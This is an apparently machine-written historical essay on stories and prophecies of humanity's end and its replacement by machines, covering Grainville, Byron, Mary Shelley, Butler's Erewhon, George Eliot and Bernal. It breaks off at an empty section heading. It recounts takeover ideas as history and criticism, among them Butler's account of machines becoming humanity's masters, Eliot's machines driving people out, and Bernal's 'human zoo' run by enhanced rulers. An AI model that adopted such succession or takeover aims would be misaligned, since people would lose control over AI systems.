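# The "end of man" in stories and prophecies of artificial intelligence replacing humanity

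## What does the "end of man" mean, and when did people first imagine it?

The "end of man" is the claim that humanity, or a certain idea of the human being, is about to disappear. In its best-known modern form, people build artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than themselves, and it takes humanity's place by force, by slow displacement or with human consent. Writers have told versions of this story for more than 160 years. Scientists and engineers have since presented it as a forecast, sometimes with a date, and some people now welcome it. Much of the story is older, though, because by 1826 novelists and poets had already imagined what it might be like for the species to disappear and who might be left to regret it.

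Both "end" and "man" are ambiguous. "Man" can mean the biological species *Homo sapiens*, or a longer line of descent that includes *Homo sapiens* and whatever comes from us, by birth or by design. What counts as an ending depends on which meaning is used. The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan notes in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020) that in 1863 William King proposed that bones from the Neander valley belonged to an extinct species of the genus *Homo*. If "man" means a species, then one kind of man had already ended. If it means the whole line, man had continued, and by the same reasoning humanity could live on in its machines, as some who welcome replacement say it would.

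"Man" can also mean an idea of the human being as rational, self-governing and set above the animals. That idea can end while everyone stays alive, and this kind of ending interested the philosophers Michel Foucault and Jacques Derrida in the 1960s and, more recently, the media theorist Joanna Zylinska. "End" can mean a finish or a purpose, so someone who calls AI the end of man may mean that it will kill us or that our purpose was to produce it.

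A few other terms need defining. A *trope* is a plot, image or figure that recurs across many works and carries assumptions with it. *Eschatology* is a religious or secular doctrine about the final fate of people and the world. An *apocalypse* is a story in which the present world is destroyed or judged and its meaning is revealed, usually followed by a new world. *Extinction* is the permanent disappearance of a species, with no judgement or renewal implied. *Superintelligence* means an AI far better than the best humans at almost all intellectual work. *Transhumanism* is the movement to use technology to take people beyond present human limits. A transhumanist may therefore see the end of *Homo sapiens* in its current form as an improvement.

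Stories about the end of man differ a great deal in setting and tone, and four questions make them easier to compare:

- Who or what succeeds human beings, if anything does?
- How do humans go: through violence, decline, choice, or gradual change into something else?
- Who judges whether the loss matters?
- Who is left to tell the story, and to whom?

### Endings that keep their meaning

In the oldest Jewish and Christian accounts of the end, God destroys the world and humanity comes through it. In the Book of Daniel, which most scholars date to the second century BC, four beasts representing four kingdoms rise out of the sea. A heavenly court judges them, and the dead later wake, some to everlasting life and others to shame. In Revelation, the last book of the New Testament, war, famine and plague kill a large part of mankind. The old heaven and earth pass away, God judges the dead out of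 written books, and a new heaven and a new earth appear. The destruction reveals what history was about, which roughly fits the Greek word *apokalypsis*, meaning an unveiling. God is there to judge the loss, and John, the narrator, witnesses everything beforehand in a vision and writes it down for people who can still act on it.

Under this doctrine, human extinction was nearly a contradiction in terms. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who has written a history of the subject, gives two reasons in Salon's *We're all gonna die!* (2023). Christians believed that every human being is immortal, which would make humanity immortal too. They also believed that humanity has a part in God's plan. The wicked often prosper in this life while the righteous suffer, and a final judgement can only put that right if there are people to judge. Christians expected a transformed world in which human beings would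 still exist, in heaven or in hell.

Some Greek philosophers had found it easier to imagine a world without people. In the sixth century BC, Xenophanes inferred from marine fossils on Malta and Paros that the Earth alternates between wet and dry phases. He thought that each wet phase drowns the whole human race, that each dry phase brings it back, and that this has happened infinitely many times. Empedocles and the Stoics held similar views. Torres calls this extinction in the "weak" sense, which is temporary, as opposed to the "strong" sense, which is permanent. Moynihan finds the same pattern in Plato, whose cataclysms wipe out earlier humanities within an eternal cycle, and in the Roman poet Lucretius, who wrote of humankind perishing but thought that time makes up for every loss.

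### What kept permanent extinction out of mind

Moynihan argues more broadly that permanent extinction is a modern idea, which nobody could properly hold until a few centuries ago. He distinguishes it sharply from apocalypse, which carries a moral lesson and which value survives, in an afterlife, in the gods or in a reborn creation. Extinction carries no lesson, and the physical universe goes on without purpose after the only creatures known to find purpose in it have gone. A believer may look forward to an apocalypse because it brings justice, whereas extinction would leave every injustice uncorrected.

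On his account, two old assumptions blocked the idea. The first, which philosophers call the principle of plenitude, was that nature leaves no genuine possibility unfilled. Since humans exist, they are plainly possible, so if they vanished, nature would sooner or later produce them again, on this planet or another. The second was that the universe is rational and moral. Creating a species and then losing it for ever looks like waste, which such a universe should not contain. The two beliefs support each other, which may help to explain why they lasted so long.

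The new astronomy of the seventeenth century did less damage to them than one might expect. Scholars came to accept that planets and suns can perish, but most also supposed that the other planets had humanlike inhabitants. A destroyed world was therefore replaceable. The blocks gave way in stages, and from several directions:

- **Logic.** Around 1100 the Persian theologian al-Ghazali developed ways of treating possibility as a matter of logical coherence, whatever experience had shown so far. From about 1300 Christian thinkers such as William of Ockham could describe a possible world with no human minds in it, though they were sure that God would never make one.
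- **Fossils.** Naturalists puzzled in the 1740s over the remains of huge unknown beasts from Siberia and America. By 1800 the French anatomist Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct species, so nature evidently did let things go.
- **Human uniqueness.** In the 1770s the philosopher Baron d'Holbach wrote that if the Earth were to perish, our species would irreversibly disappear with it. This removed the spare humanities on other planets.
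- **Ethics.** In 1781 Immanuel Kant published his critique of the way people read their moral wishes into their theories of nature. We may like to think that valuable things are indestructible, but our liking it is no evidence.

The geologist Georges Buffon, who accepted prehistoric extinctions in the 1750s, later asked which animals would inherit the Earth after us. This was an early version, without machines, of the question of what would replace humanity.

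People came to accept only gradually that humanity could disappear for good. In 1796 Pierre-Simon Laplace thought a collision with a comet unlikely in any given period but increasingly probable over long ones, yet he remained confident that civilisation would then start again. Moynihan notes that in 1918 many people still believed that humanlike beings would inevitably re-evolve. His timeline shows that a few writers could imagine permanent human extinction by the 1770s, but it does not show that many people believed in the idea.

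Torres puts the change later, in the nineteenth century, and attributes it to different causes: the decline of Christian belief among the educated classes, and the second law of thermodynamics, from which physicists in the 1850s concluded that the Sun would burn out and the universe would run down to a lifeless equilibrium. Earlier writers had imagined fatal comets and sunspots, but they had little evidence and few people took them seriously. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 scholarly review, cites both Moynihan and Torres for the detailed history. Their dates differ largely because Moynihan looks for when permanent extinction became conceivable, while Torres looks for when science supplied a credible cause.

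Torres's account also covers only the Western world. Moynihan generalises about ancient mythologies everywhere, but the ancient authorities in his timeline are Greek and Roman, so the wider claim needs wider evidence. In *Elites Against Extinction*, a critic in the Los Angeles Review of Books objects that he presents the discovery as a triumph of the Enlightenment and never uses the word "eugenics", the project of improving the human stock by controlling who has children. The objection has some force, because Moynihan's own timeline records that fears of extinction gave way after Darwin to fears of degeneration, the eugenicists' main theme. But it doesn't undermine his chronology. The publisher Urbanomic's description of *X-Risk* goes beyond chronology and denies that the modern concern is "a secular reprise of religious prophecies". A new idea can still borrow an old plot, and whether predictions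 about AI do so is disputed.

### The last man

Fiction about human extinction began half a century before physicists had a mechanism for it, with *Le Dernier Homme* (*The Last Man*), a prose epic by the French priest Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville. In 1792 he preached a funeral oration for citizens killed in the Revolution, promising his listeners abundance and the rule of the people. According to Audrey Borowski, a historian of ideas, he then fell into poverty and social exile, largely because of his oath to the revolutionary constitution. He killed himself in February 1805, and the book was published after his death. The publisher of the 1806 English version passed it off as an original work.

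The narrator enters a cave in the ruins of Palmyra, where a spirit shows him the future in enchanted mirrors. Crops are failing and people have lost the ability to have children. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Cousin de Grainville, Jean-Baptiste*, millennia of peace and growth have worn out the planet. One fertile couple remains, Omegarus and Syderia. The Spirit of the Earth, who wants to survive, wants them to have children, but God wants the human race to end. The first Adam, whom God has cursed to watch the fate of his sinful descendants, tells the couple that their children would destroy each other over the last harvests. Omegarus sees these descendants in a vision as degenerate cannibals and abandons Syderia to die. Walking through what used to be Paris, he finds only dust and a statue of Napoleon, and complains that there is not even a stone to weep over.

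Grainville's God causes the end of humanity and approves of it, as in an ordinary apocalypse, but the book leaves out the judgement and reward that gave such an ending its meaning. The spirit promises that Omegarus will hasten the day on which the just receive their reward, but that day does not come. Borowski points out that neither the resurrection of the dead nor the final judgement takes place, and that the narrator gets no answer when he asks what happens afterwards. Grainville also saw that no descendants would be left to remember the last man, so the spirit wants people to know of him before his birth.

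Lord Byron left God out of the end of the world in *Darkness*, a poem he wrote in the summer of 1816. The eruption of Mount Tambora in Indonesia the year before had thrown ash into the upper atmosphere, which cooled much of the world and led to famines. Rumours that the end was coming, which people traced to a "Bologna Prophecy", were also spreading, according to Catherine Redford, a scholar of Romantic literature. In the poem the sun goes out. People burn thrones, palaces and huts for light, then the forests. War stops for a moment but resumes when food runs short, and the starving eat one another. Only a dog stays loyal, guarding its master's corpse until it dies. The last two men in a great city are enemies. They meet at the embers of an altar, blow them into a small flame, see each other's faces and die of the shock.

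Byron gives no reason for the darkness, and nobody deserves it more than anyone else. People burn the altar for fuel. Nature dies along with humanity, leaving "a lump of death—a chaos of hard clay". No one survives to mourn, and the story is told by a dreamer who calls it "a dream, which was not all a dream".

Thomas Campbell restored the consolation in 1823 with a short poem whose last man watches the end contentedly, certain of a place in heaven. Two years later reviewers noticed the likeness to Byron and accused Campbell of plagiarism. He replied that Byron had taken the idea from him in conversation some fifteen years earlier. The press found this very funny, and one magazine wondered how Campbell could bear "to produce a last Last Man". A glut of poems and tales on the theme followed in 1826, including a satire by Thomas Hood. The death of the species had become a cliché within about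 twenty years of its invention, and Redford's account of this episode is a useful corrective to the solemn version of the history.

Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* appeared in that crowded year, which hurt its reception. The *Literary Gazette* called it a "sickening repetition of horrors", and readers largely forgot it until scholars took it up again in the 1960s. Her father, the philosopher William Godwin, was reading the English translation of Grainville's book on 10 January 1826, according to *Texts Godwin Read* in William Godwin's Diary. Her family therefore knew of the book, but this does not show that she had read it.

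In her story, a plague of unknown origin spreads across the world, and survivors leave England for the south of Europe in the autumn of 2096. Three are still alive when an accident leaves the narrator, Lionel Verney, alone. The third volume opens by listing the signs that a reader of Revelation would expect, including storm, thunderbolt and earthquake, and then says that "none of these things accompanied our fall!" It is spring, the flowers are out, the animals have plenty to eat, and only people are dying. Moynihan regards the novel as the first proper depiction of a catastrophe in which the rest of nature outlives humanity.

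Verney mourns more than his family and friends. He says a long farewell to parliaments, ships, engineering, philosophy, architecture, sculpture, music and the stage, and to man as "the lord of created nature". He says that listing these losses shows him how great man was. In Italy he sees goats feeding with their young and picks up a rock to kill the male, then throws it wide. He prefers Rome, where at least the ruins are human, though sheep now graze on the Palatine hill. On what he takes to be New Year's Day he climbs St Peter's and carves the year 2100 into its topmost stone as the last year of the world.

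Shelley's *The Last Man* is only partly secular. Laura Todeschini (2025), in *The World Was All Before Them*, contrasts Grainville's theological frame with Shelley's catastrophe, which unfolds outside any providential design and offers no redemption. This is right about the plot, in which nobody discovers a reason for the plague, but less true of Verney, the last man. He refuses suicide because he believes he is the subject of "the visible laws of the invisible God", and he admits that he would gladly die if he saw only a blind power at work in the seasons. He closes his book under the eye of "the Supreme". Verney needs this faith, but Shelley gives the reader no sign that he is right.

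Complete extinction would leave no one to read about it, so each of these writers had to bend the premise a little to supply a reader. Mary Shelley takes more trouble over this than Byron. Her narrator, Verney, finds writing materials in a dead author's study, beside an unfinished dedication to posterity, and dedicates his own book to "the illustrious dead". Then he wonders whether a pair of lovers may have survived somewhere, whose children will one day come to Rome and want to know what happened. In a frame story, the text reaches the nineteenth century as scattered pages found in the cave of the Sibyl, the prophetess of Cumae. Todeschini observes that this leaves it unclear whether the book is history or prophecy.

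### From last man to rival species

Nothing replaces humanity in Grainville, Byron or *The Last Man*. Mary Shelley had imagined a successor eight years before *The Last Man*, in *Frankenstein, or The Modern Prometheus* (1818). Stories of artificial people were already very old by then, but had any of them put the whole species in danger?

The obvious candidate is the golem, an artificial man in Jewish legend whose maker brings him to life with sacred letters or names. In the Talmudic passage in Sefaria's *The Golem*, the sage Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him and gets no reply. Zeira concludes that the man is the work of the sages and tells him to return to his dust. The man threatens no one, and the danger appears much later, in seventeenth-century accounts of a clay household servant with the Hebrew word for "truth" on his forehead. The golem keeps growing,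 and his maker must rub out one letter, which leaves the word for "dead". In the version by the Christian writer Christoph Arnold, the golem kills his maker, as the golem scholar Cathy Gelbin notes.

In the eighteenth century, Rabbi Jacob Emden recorded a family tradition about his ancestor Rabbi Eliyahu of Chelm, which Shnayer Leiman translates in *Did a Disciple of the Maharal Create a Golem?*. As the golem grew, Eliyahu feared that it "would destroy the universe". He pulled the holy name from its forehead, and it crumbled to dust, doing no harm beyond scarring his face. The threat comes from the size of a single golem, which has little will of its own and no offspring, and it ends when the maker removes the name. That may be why the figure later suited the computer so well. The scholar of Jewish mysticism Gershom Scholem persuaded the builders of a new computer at Israel's Weizmann Institute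 to call it "Golem Aleph" before its dedication in June 1965, according to the National Library of Israel's *The Maharal’s Robot*.

Unlike the golem, Victor Frankenstein's creature speaks, reads, reasons and wants company. After a family he has secretly admired recoils from him in horror and the son beats him with a stick, he declares "everlasting war against the species". But he then offers to go to the wilds of South America and leave humans alone if Victor makes him a mate to go with him. Victor agrees, starts work on a remote Scottish island, and stops with the second body half finished.

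He does not know what the female's character will be, and she may be far worse than the male. The male has sworn to avoid mankind, but she, as "a thinking and reasoning animal", may reject a compact made before she existed. The two may hate each other. Even if they keep their word and emigrate, they will want children, and "a race of devils" may then make human existence "precarious and full of terror". He decides he has no right to secure his own peace by endangering all future generations, so he tears the body to pieces while the creature watches through the window.

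Grainville's Omegarus faced almost the same choice. Both men prevent the birth of a line of descendants they judge monstrous, but Omegarus ends humanity by doing so, while Victor believes he is saving it. Shelley makes Victor's judgement harder to trust, because the creature has already told his own story, in which the violence follows from human cruelty. Victor assumes the worst and never tests whether the creature would have kept the peace with a companion. The creature suffers for Victor's caution, and before long so do Victor's own friends.

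The anthropologist Nathaniel Dominy and his co-author Justin Yeakel read the scene as an early grasp of competitive exclusion, Dartmouth (2016) reported. This is the principle that one of two species competing for the same resources will drive out the other, and biologists formally defined it only in the 1930s. Using estimates of human population density for 1816, the researchers modelled the spread of a founding pair. Humans fared worst if the pair settled in South America, where fewer people would compete with them, and could go extinct in as little as 4,000 years. The researchers offer this as a thought experiment, and it should be read only as that. The creature says that he does not eat what humans eat, which would reduce the competition, and Victor never mentions food. Victor fears that a second kind of thinking being would multiply on Earth, with intentions he cannot know and no obligation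 to keep its parents' promises.

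## When did machines become humanity's expected heirs?

Victor Frankenstein feared his creatures because they might have children. Machines did not have children, so nobody had the same reason to fear them as a rival species. By the 1840s this was a little less clear, because British factories had begun to build machines with other machines. The narrator of *Coningsby* (1844), a novel by the future prime minister Benjamin Disraeli, says that seeing this in Manchester fills the mind with "curious, and even awful, speculation". Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin's *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018) traces the idea of machines that reproduce and evolve, mostly in English-language sources, and finds that it took shape in the 1860s, within a decade of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859).

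Darwin argued that every species produces more young than can survive, that the young resemble their parents but differ from them slightly, and that those with helpful differences live to pass them on. Over enough generations this process, natural selection, produces new species and drives old ones extinct without anyone having to plan it.

In July 1860 the American botanist Asa Gray, reviewing Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* in *The Atlantic*, explained natural selection by comparing species to boats. People fit a new rig or rudder to an old boat, keep the best sorts for each use and let the others wear out. In time one primitive boat gives rise to the scow, the skiff and the sloop, and the forms in between disappear. Gray acknowledged that the comparison assumed boats could reproduce ("If boats could engender"). Taylor and Dorin's *Babbage Meets Darwin* calls Gray's comparison perhaps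 the first published analogy between the evolution of living things and that of technology. Three years later Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand, reversed the analogy by applying ideas about the evolution of species to machines.

### A letter to a newspaper

Samuel Butler understood Darwin's theory well when he applied it to machines. He had emigrated to New Zealand in 1859 after refusing to enter the Church, and in December 1862 he explained the theory in a dialogue for *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. His example was the settlers' cats, which had multiplied by eating the quail. Once prey ran short, famine would kill the weaker and less cunning cats, and the breed would improve as a flock does when a farmer culls it. *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), a posthumous collection of Butler's New Zealand writing, includes a letter in which Darwin recommends the dialogue to an editor for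 "giving so clear and accurate a view" of his theory.

Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in *The Press* on 13 June 1863, as a letter signed "Cellarius". Butler begins by contrasting the slow progress of animals and plants with the rapid progress of machinery, which all goes back to the lever and had by then reached the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern*. He proposes that machines are a new kingdom of nature, which follows the animals as the animals followed the plants.

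In this kingdom, "subservience to the use of man" plays the role that natural selection plays among animals, because people keep making the machines they find useful and stop making the rest. Butler even finds a useless organ like those that reveal an animal's ancestry. The small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe is what remains of a broad, flat base that kept the hot pipe from marking the table. He also traces watches back to the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and suggests that clocks may die out, as the early reptiles did, if everyone comes to carry a watch.

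Butler writes that people often debated what sort of creature would succeed man in "the supremacy of the earth", and he answers that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He argues that people give machines more power to run and regulate themselves every day, and that this power will be to machines what intellect has been to humans. He predicts that over the ages humans will become the inferior race, in self-control as well as in strength, because machines will feel no jealousy, avarice or guilt.

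Butler predicts that humans will then be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and he presents this as good news. We treat our animals kindly on the whole, he writes, and our taste for meat has added more to their happiness than it has taken away. He adds that the machines cannot eat us and will need us to feed and mend them, bury their dead and deliver their young. If mankind died out, he argues, they would be at least as badly off as the British would be if every other animal in the country died and all foreign trade stopped.

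This protection lasts only until machines can reproduce unaided. Butler thinks that day is very remote, but he notes that people are working towards it, since nothing would please them more than "a fertile union between two steam engines".

Butler's tone then changes. He argues that machine supremacy is only a question of time, because more people every day spend their lives tending machines, and he calls for "war to the death" against them. He wants people to destroy every machine, without exception, and return to the condition of the first humans. If anyone objects that this is impossible, he says, the objection proves that the mischief is already done and our servitude has begun.

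Butler's last step treats whatever people cannot give up as their master, and no reply can get round it, which should make a reader suspicious. The farmers of Canterbury could not have given up sheep either, but sheep did not rule them. Butler had also just written that humans and machines depend on each other, and mutual dependence does not show which is in charge. In his letter, unlike in the stories of the last man, man could lose his place as ruler of the Earth and go on living in some comfort for as long as his successors had a use for him.

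### Limbs and parasites

Two years later Butler told readers of the same newspaper that "Cellarius" had been wrong. He wrote "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night-thoughts") after his return to England, and *The Press* printed it on 29 July 1865. "Lucubratio Ebria" argues that it is a mistake to treat machines as separate beings that will triumph over mankind, because they are human limbs. Animals' limbs change over millions of years without forethought, but humans can deliberately add limbs outside the body, and so man has become a "vertebrate machinate mammal". The first such limb was a stick, which helped our ape ancestors to walk upright and later served them as a weapon and a lever. The essay also describes an umbrella as an organ for wet weather, a pocket-book as a store for part of the memory, and a train as a foot that five hundred people can own at once.

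On this theory machines are limbs, so they could not replace humanity, but they could divide it, because a rich man has far more of them than a poor one. Butler concludes, deadpan, that rich and poor are now the principal varieties of the human race and that the Rothschilds are the most astonishing organisms the world has seen. He also judges whole peoples by their tools, and describes the life of tribes with few of them as "scarcely human".

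Butler had not given up the rival idea. On 1 July 1865, four weeks before "Lucubratio Ebria" appeared in Christchurch, a London paper, *The Reasoner*, printed his enlarged version of the 1863 letter, as he records in the prefaces to *Erewhon*. He put both theories into that novel, published in 1872. Its English narrator discovers a hidden country whose people are horrified by his pocket watch. Centuries earlier, a philosopher had convinced their ancestors that machines would supplant the human race, and after a civil war they destroyed their machines and forbade further progress. The narrator translates the philosopher's treatise, "The Book of the Machines".

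The philosopher in *Erewhon* first defends the possibility that machines will become conscious. He argues that anyone who had seen the Earth as a hot ball with a cooling crust would have wrongly denied that consciousness could ever arise there. A mollusc has little consciousness, he says, and machines have advanced far faster than animals. He fears the "extraordinary rapidity" with which machines are turning into something else, not any existing machine.

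He then argues against the comforting idea that machines cannot breed without people. Red clover has a reproductive system even though it cannot breed without bees. Nor does a steam engine have to copy itself to reproduce, because specialised machines make its parts and a further stage of manufacture assembles them, much as ants divide the work of reproduction within a colony.

Butler also gives a better account here of how people would lose control. Machines live on human self-interest as parasites live on a host, and have "preyed upon man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests". People profit from each improvement, so they put ever more labour into helping machines multiply. Stokers, miners and coal merchants all work to feed the engines. Steam power has let the population grow to a size that only steam power can support, so suddenly losing it would bring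 anarchy. Machines also make the strong and the weak more nearly equal, which weakens selection for bodily strength, and the human body may dwindle to a rudiment. By then man may have become the parasite, "an affectionate machine-tickling aphid". The bondage comes so gradually that no clash between people and machines ever provokes resistance.

The philosopher appeals to pride to explain why comfortable domestication would be bad. He says he would lose all self-respect if his ancestors had not been human, and the thought of descendants that surpass the human race horrifies him just as much. Darwin had just told Butler's readers that they did have such ancestors. A reader who could accept descent from apes without losing self-respect might fairly ask why machine descendants should be worse.

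Butler gives the theory that machines are human limbs to the philosopher's opponents, who lost the war. In *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy*, Barry Allen (2023) doubts that the two sides' arguments really differ, and both do refuse to draw a firm line between machines and living bodies. But they disagree about who inherits the Earth, because if machines are limbs, the heirs are still human beings, with more equipment.

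### How seriously did Butler mean it?

Some reviewers took the machine chapters as an attack on Darwin, and SF Encyclopedia's *Butler, Samuel* still describes them as a harsh parody that tries to reduce his theory to absurdity. Butler denied this at once. In a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, he called the theory that machines would supplant humanity "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun". He put it into the book to show how easily a little ingenuity could make an absurd proposition plausible. His target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), Bishop Joseph Butler's defence of Christianity by comparison with nature. In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler complained that no reviewer had noticed which book this example of "the specious misuse of analogy" was aimed at, but he still did not name it.

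Fifteen years later Butler wrote that everything else he had published on biology was a development of the machine chapters. Allen gives this more weight than the letter, and remarks that a satirist who expects readers to miss his intention is writing in the wrong genre. In a preface added in 1901, Butler says that his second article, on machines from "a different point of view", led him to his theory of life, which he still thought "quite sound", but he makes no such claim for the letter of 1863. So he was probably in earnest when he denied that tools and organs are different in kind, and probably did not expect machines to take over.

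Others have drawn the line between joke and serious argument differently. According to *darwin among the machines*, a note on Joost Rekveld's website, the historian of technology Lewis Mumford discounted only Butler's closing call to destroy every machine. In *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'* (2014), Henry Atmore calls the question of Butler's seriousness "moot" and reconstructs the arguments one by one without settling it. Butler's later readers did not need to settle it either. The mathematician Alan Turing cited *Erewhon* when he discussed machines taking control.

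### Do machines evolve as animals do?

Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and something that selects. Machines have a version of each, and humans play a part in all three that they do not play in the evolution of wild animals.

Engineers vary machines to solve problems, whereas variation in Darwin's theory arises without regard to what the animal needs. Allen therefore calls the evolution of technology Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals change in response to their needs and pass the changes on. The speed of machines' progress impressed Butler, but machines change faster than animals partly because people plan the changes. Their rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that they are escaping human control.

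Machines inherit designs from one another, and people keep those designs in drawings, patterns and workers' skills. Butler's example of clover shows that a living thing may rely on another species to reproduce, which is a good answer to the claim that machines cannot breed at all. But an old engine passes on its design only if somebody decides to copy it. An engineer can also borrow a part from a clock or a loom, while an animal inherits only from its own ancestors.

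Butler himself says that human use does the selecting, so the process resembles the breeding of sheep more than the struggle among wild cats. Atmore points out that Darwin notoriously blurred natural with artificial selection, and counts this among the targets of Butler's satire. Sheep grow woollier because farmers want wool, and by the same reasoning machines chosen for their usefulness should become more useful, but in 1863 Butler gives no reason why they should also become masters.

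In *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler explains how people's choices about machines could lead to a result that no one would have chosen. Buyers choose what they want, but what they want may harm them, or may harm everybody once enough of them have bought it. Each owner of a steam engine might gain from buying it while the population as a whole came to depend on steam.

Even so, machines that depend on human buyers do not fully compete with humans. They would do so only if they could get their own fuel and materials and copy themselves without anybody's consent. Frankenstein's creatures might have competed with human beings for land, but a Victorian engine competed with other engines for a buyer's money and not with its owner. It could put a weaver out of work, but the mill owner made that decision and took the profit. Butler's 1865 essay fits this case better than his 1863 letter, because it describes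 people with many mechanical limbs pulling ahead of people with few.

Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, imagined something close to this in about 1867. "Ye Machine", a paper he wrote for a Cambridge discussion club, describes a device with many wheels. Whenever two wheels turned together, a band between them tightened, so that the movement of one later tended to move the other. The device would thus learn to associate one thing with another. Marshall wrote that it might also "make others like itself", and that these copies would vary by accident. Those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and stay active longest. No buyer does the selecting here, so the principle really is Darwin's. Marshall's subject was how much of the mind a mechanism could explain, and he thought natural selection might even give such machines sympathy and moral character.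 The paper remained unpublished until 1994, so almost nobody outside the club could have known of it.

### Eliot's silent planet

George Eliot wrote about the end of man and a machine that needs no human help in "Shadows of the Coming Race", a chapter of *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879). The narrator, Theophrastus, argues with his friend Trost, whose name is German for "consolation". Trost assures him that machinery will soon do all the unpleasant work and free people for loftier purposes. Theophrastus worries about the people who are not fit for anything loftier. He has seen a machine at the Bank of England weigh gold sovereigns and reject the light ones. He has also heard of a machine that draws correct conclusions, and he has no doubt that somebody will improve it until it can find true premises as well. He imagines the human race inventing itself "fatally out of work".

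Trost answers much as Butler had in 1865. Machines, he says, are our slaves and our limbs. They need people to build, feed and read them, and "when we cease, they cease". Theophrastus replies that if better machines need less attention, as Trost maintains, then at some point a machine will need none. It will find its own material, repair itself and reproduce by splitting or budding, whether by design or by accident. After that, natural selection "must drive men altogether out of the field".

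Theophrastus expects few people to be left by the time machines drive humanity out. Trost imagines a single brass button that does the work of all London's scavengers and leaves many minds free to enjoy science. Theophrastus compares the people freed this way to characters in fables who command demons and run out of tasks to give them. With less to do, he predicts, they will dwindle in number and health until all but a few inventors, calculators and speculators are "pale, pulpy, and cretinous", with few and sickly children. The clever will last longer, but they will wear out their nerves trying to follow the machines' discoveries and "subside like the flame of a candle in the sunlight".

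The predicted bodily decline depends on a belief common in Eliot's time, that children inherit the effects of their parents' use or disuse of their powers. Biologists no longer accept this as a general account of heredity, and idleness in one generation would not by itself produce pulpy children in the next. The argument about the loss of work is separate and does not depend on this biology. In it, machines replace the least skilled workers first and, as they improve, the most skilled.

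Eliot's machines also differ from Butler's in having no inner life. The machines in Butler's letter enjoy perpetual calm, and those in *Erewhon* may develop a new kind of mind. Theophrastus pictures a parliament of machines that send electric currents at one another "without animosity". He then imagines a planet full of mute speeches and discussions, with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence".

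Theophrastus starts from a doctrine that scientists were then debating, that consciousness accompanies the workings of the body without causing any of them. Eliot's partner, George Henry Lewes, had written on the related question of whether animals are machines. If consciousness does nothing, it gives a creature no advantage. Theophrastus calls it an "idle parasite", and a race that did the same work without it would be fitter. The argument fails if consciousness helps creatures act, because machines that could do everything people do might then need it too.

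The last man knew what he had lost, but Eliot leaves nobody to mourn humanity or benefit from its replacement. It is hard to see for whom the machines' perfect performance would be an improvement. Theophrastus does not present this as a prediction. He tells Trost that the premises "seem to be flying about in the air with other germs" and that nobody really holds them. Eliot seems to be teasing thinkers who repeat such premises without working out where they lead.

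Butler thought that Eliot had "cribbed" *Erewhon*. Taylor and Dorin think it perfectly possible that she reached the ideas independently, since she had read the *Origin* within days of its publication, knew Darwin and the philosopher Herbert Spencer, and knew Lewes's work on animals as automata. Butler had himself insisted in 1872 that the many small resemblances between *Erewhon* and Edward Bulwer-Lytton's 1871 novel *The Coming Race* were pure coincidence.

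### Bernal's mechanical man

The British physicist and Marxist J. D. Bernal combined Butler's two theories in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), arguing that the mechanical limbs people added to their bodies would become humanity's successor. The book starts where Butler's whisky drinker had left off, with an ape that picks up a stone and so adds a foreign object to its body. Clothes and spectacles continued the process. Bernal expected the decisive step to come when surgeons put the foreign object inside living tissue. He thought that a civilised worker's limbs were already "mere parasites", which consumed nine-tenths of the energy in his food and would make him ill if he didn't exercise them.

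Bernal offers the details as a fable. People begin life in an artificial womb and spend sixty to a hundred and twenty years in an ordinary body, with time for dancing, poetry and love. Then surgeons remove the brain and place it in a short, rigid cylinder of circulating fluid, with an artificial heart, lungs and digestion. Nerves connect it to telescopes, microscopes, radio and jointed limbs like a crab's. Later, brains join one another electrically, and these compound minds can outlive their members because each member passes on its memories before it dies. Eventually synthetic parts replace the brain cells too. He adds that an entirely inorganic being would be better suited to the cold emptiness of space.

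Bernal writes that "normal man is an evolutionary dead end" and that mechanical man is more truly in the tradition of evolution. This assumes that evolution has a direction, which natural selection does not give it. The process he describes is also not natural selection, since he wants people to copy evolution's methods and "short-circuit" them by design. He promises that the new life will keep "none of the substance and all of the spirit" of the old, which would make it humanity's continuation. But elsewhere in the book he admits that the psychology of a completely mechanised being "must remain a mystery", and that altering the body may have mental effects that wreck the whole organism. He therefore has no grounds for saying that the spirit would survive.

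Despite this, Bernal gave his scheme, "or something like it", about an even chance of happening. He based this estimate on an analysis of social trends, not a calculation. Scientists and technicians, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, would transform themselves while everyone else enjoyed peace and plenty. Psychology would let the rulers keep the masses docile "under the appearance of perfect freedom", and by the time anyone grew alarmed it would be too late to interfere. He saw two obstacles, both of which he expected to weaken with time. Science has to recruit talent from the whole population, and scientists feel they belong to humanity and would be shocked at the thought of abandoning it.

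Bernal writes that the result could be described either as the scientists becoming a new species and leaving humanity behind, or as "the humanity that counts" changing and leaving behind those "too stupid or too stubborn" to follow. If the Earth cannot hold both kinds, he writes, the better organised will have to reduce the numbers of the others in self-defence. He prefers a solution that he thinks "should please both sides", in which the new beings live in space and the old mankind keeps the Earth as a "human zoo", managed so skilfully that the inhabitants do not know they are there for observation and experiment. Butler had described a similar life for humans as the pets and livestock of machines, and called for war to prevent it.

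## How do human beings come to an end in fiction about AI?

Bernal's human zoo would have left most people alive, comfortable and unaware of what had happened. Fiction writers had taken up the end of humanity twenty years earlier and have imagined several other endings. People decay because machines do everything for them, or die in a revolt or a war. They die out and leave the machines as heirs, live on under machines that forbid them to do anything, or stay behind when the machines leave. Many works combine two or three of these endings. Writers favoured each ending in a particular period, and the machinery of the day explains some of the stories better than others.

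### Decay through dependence

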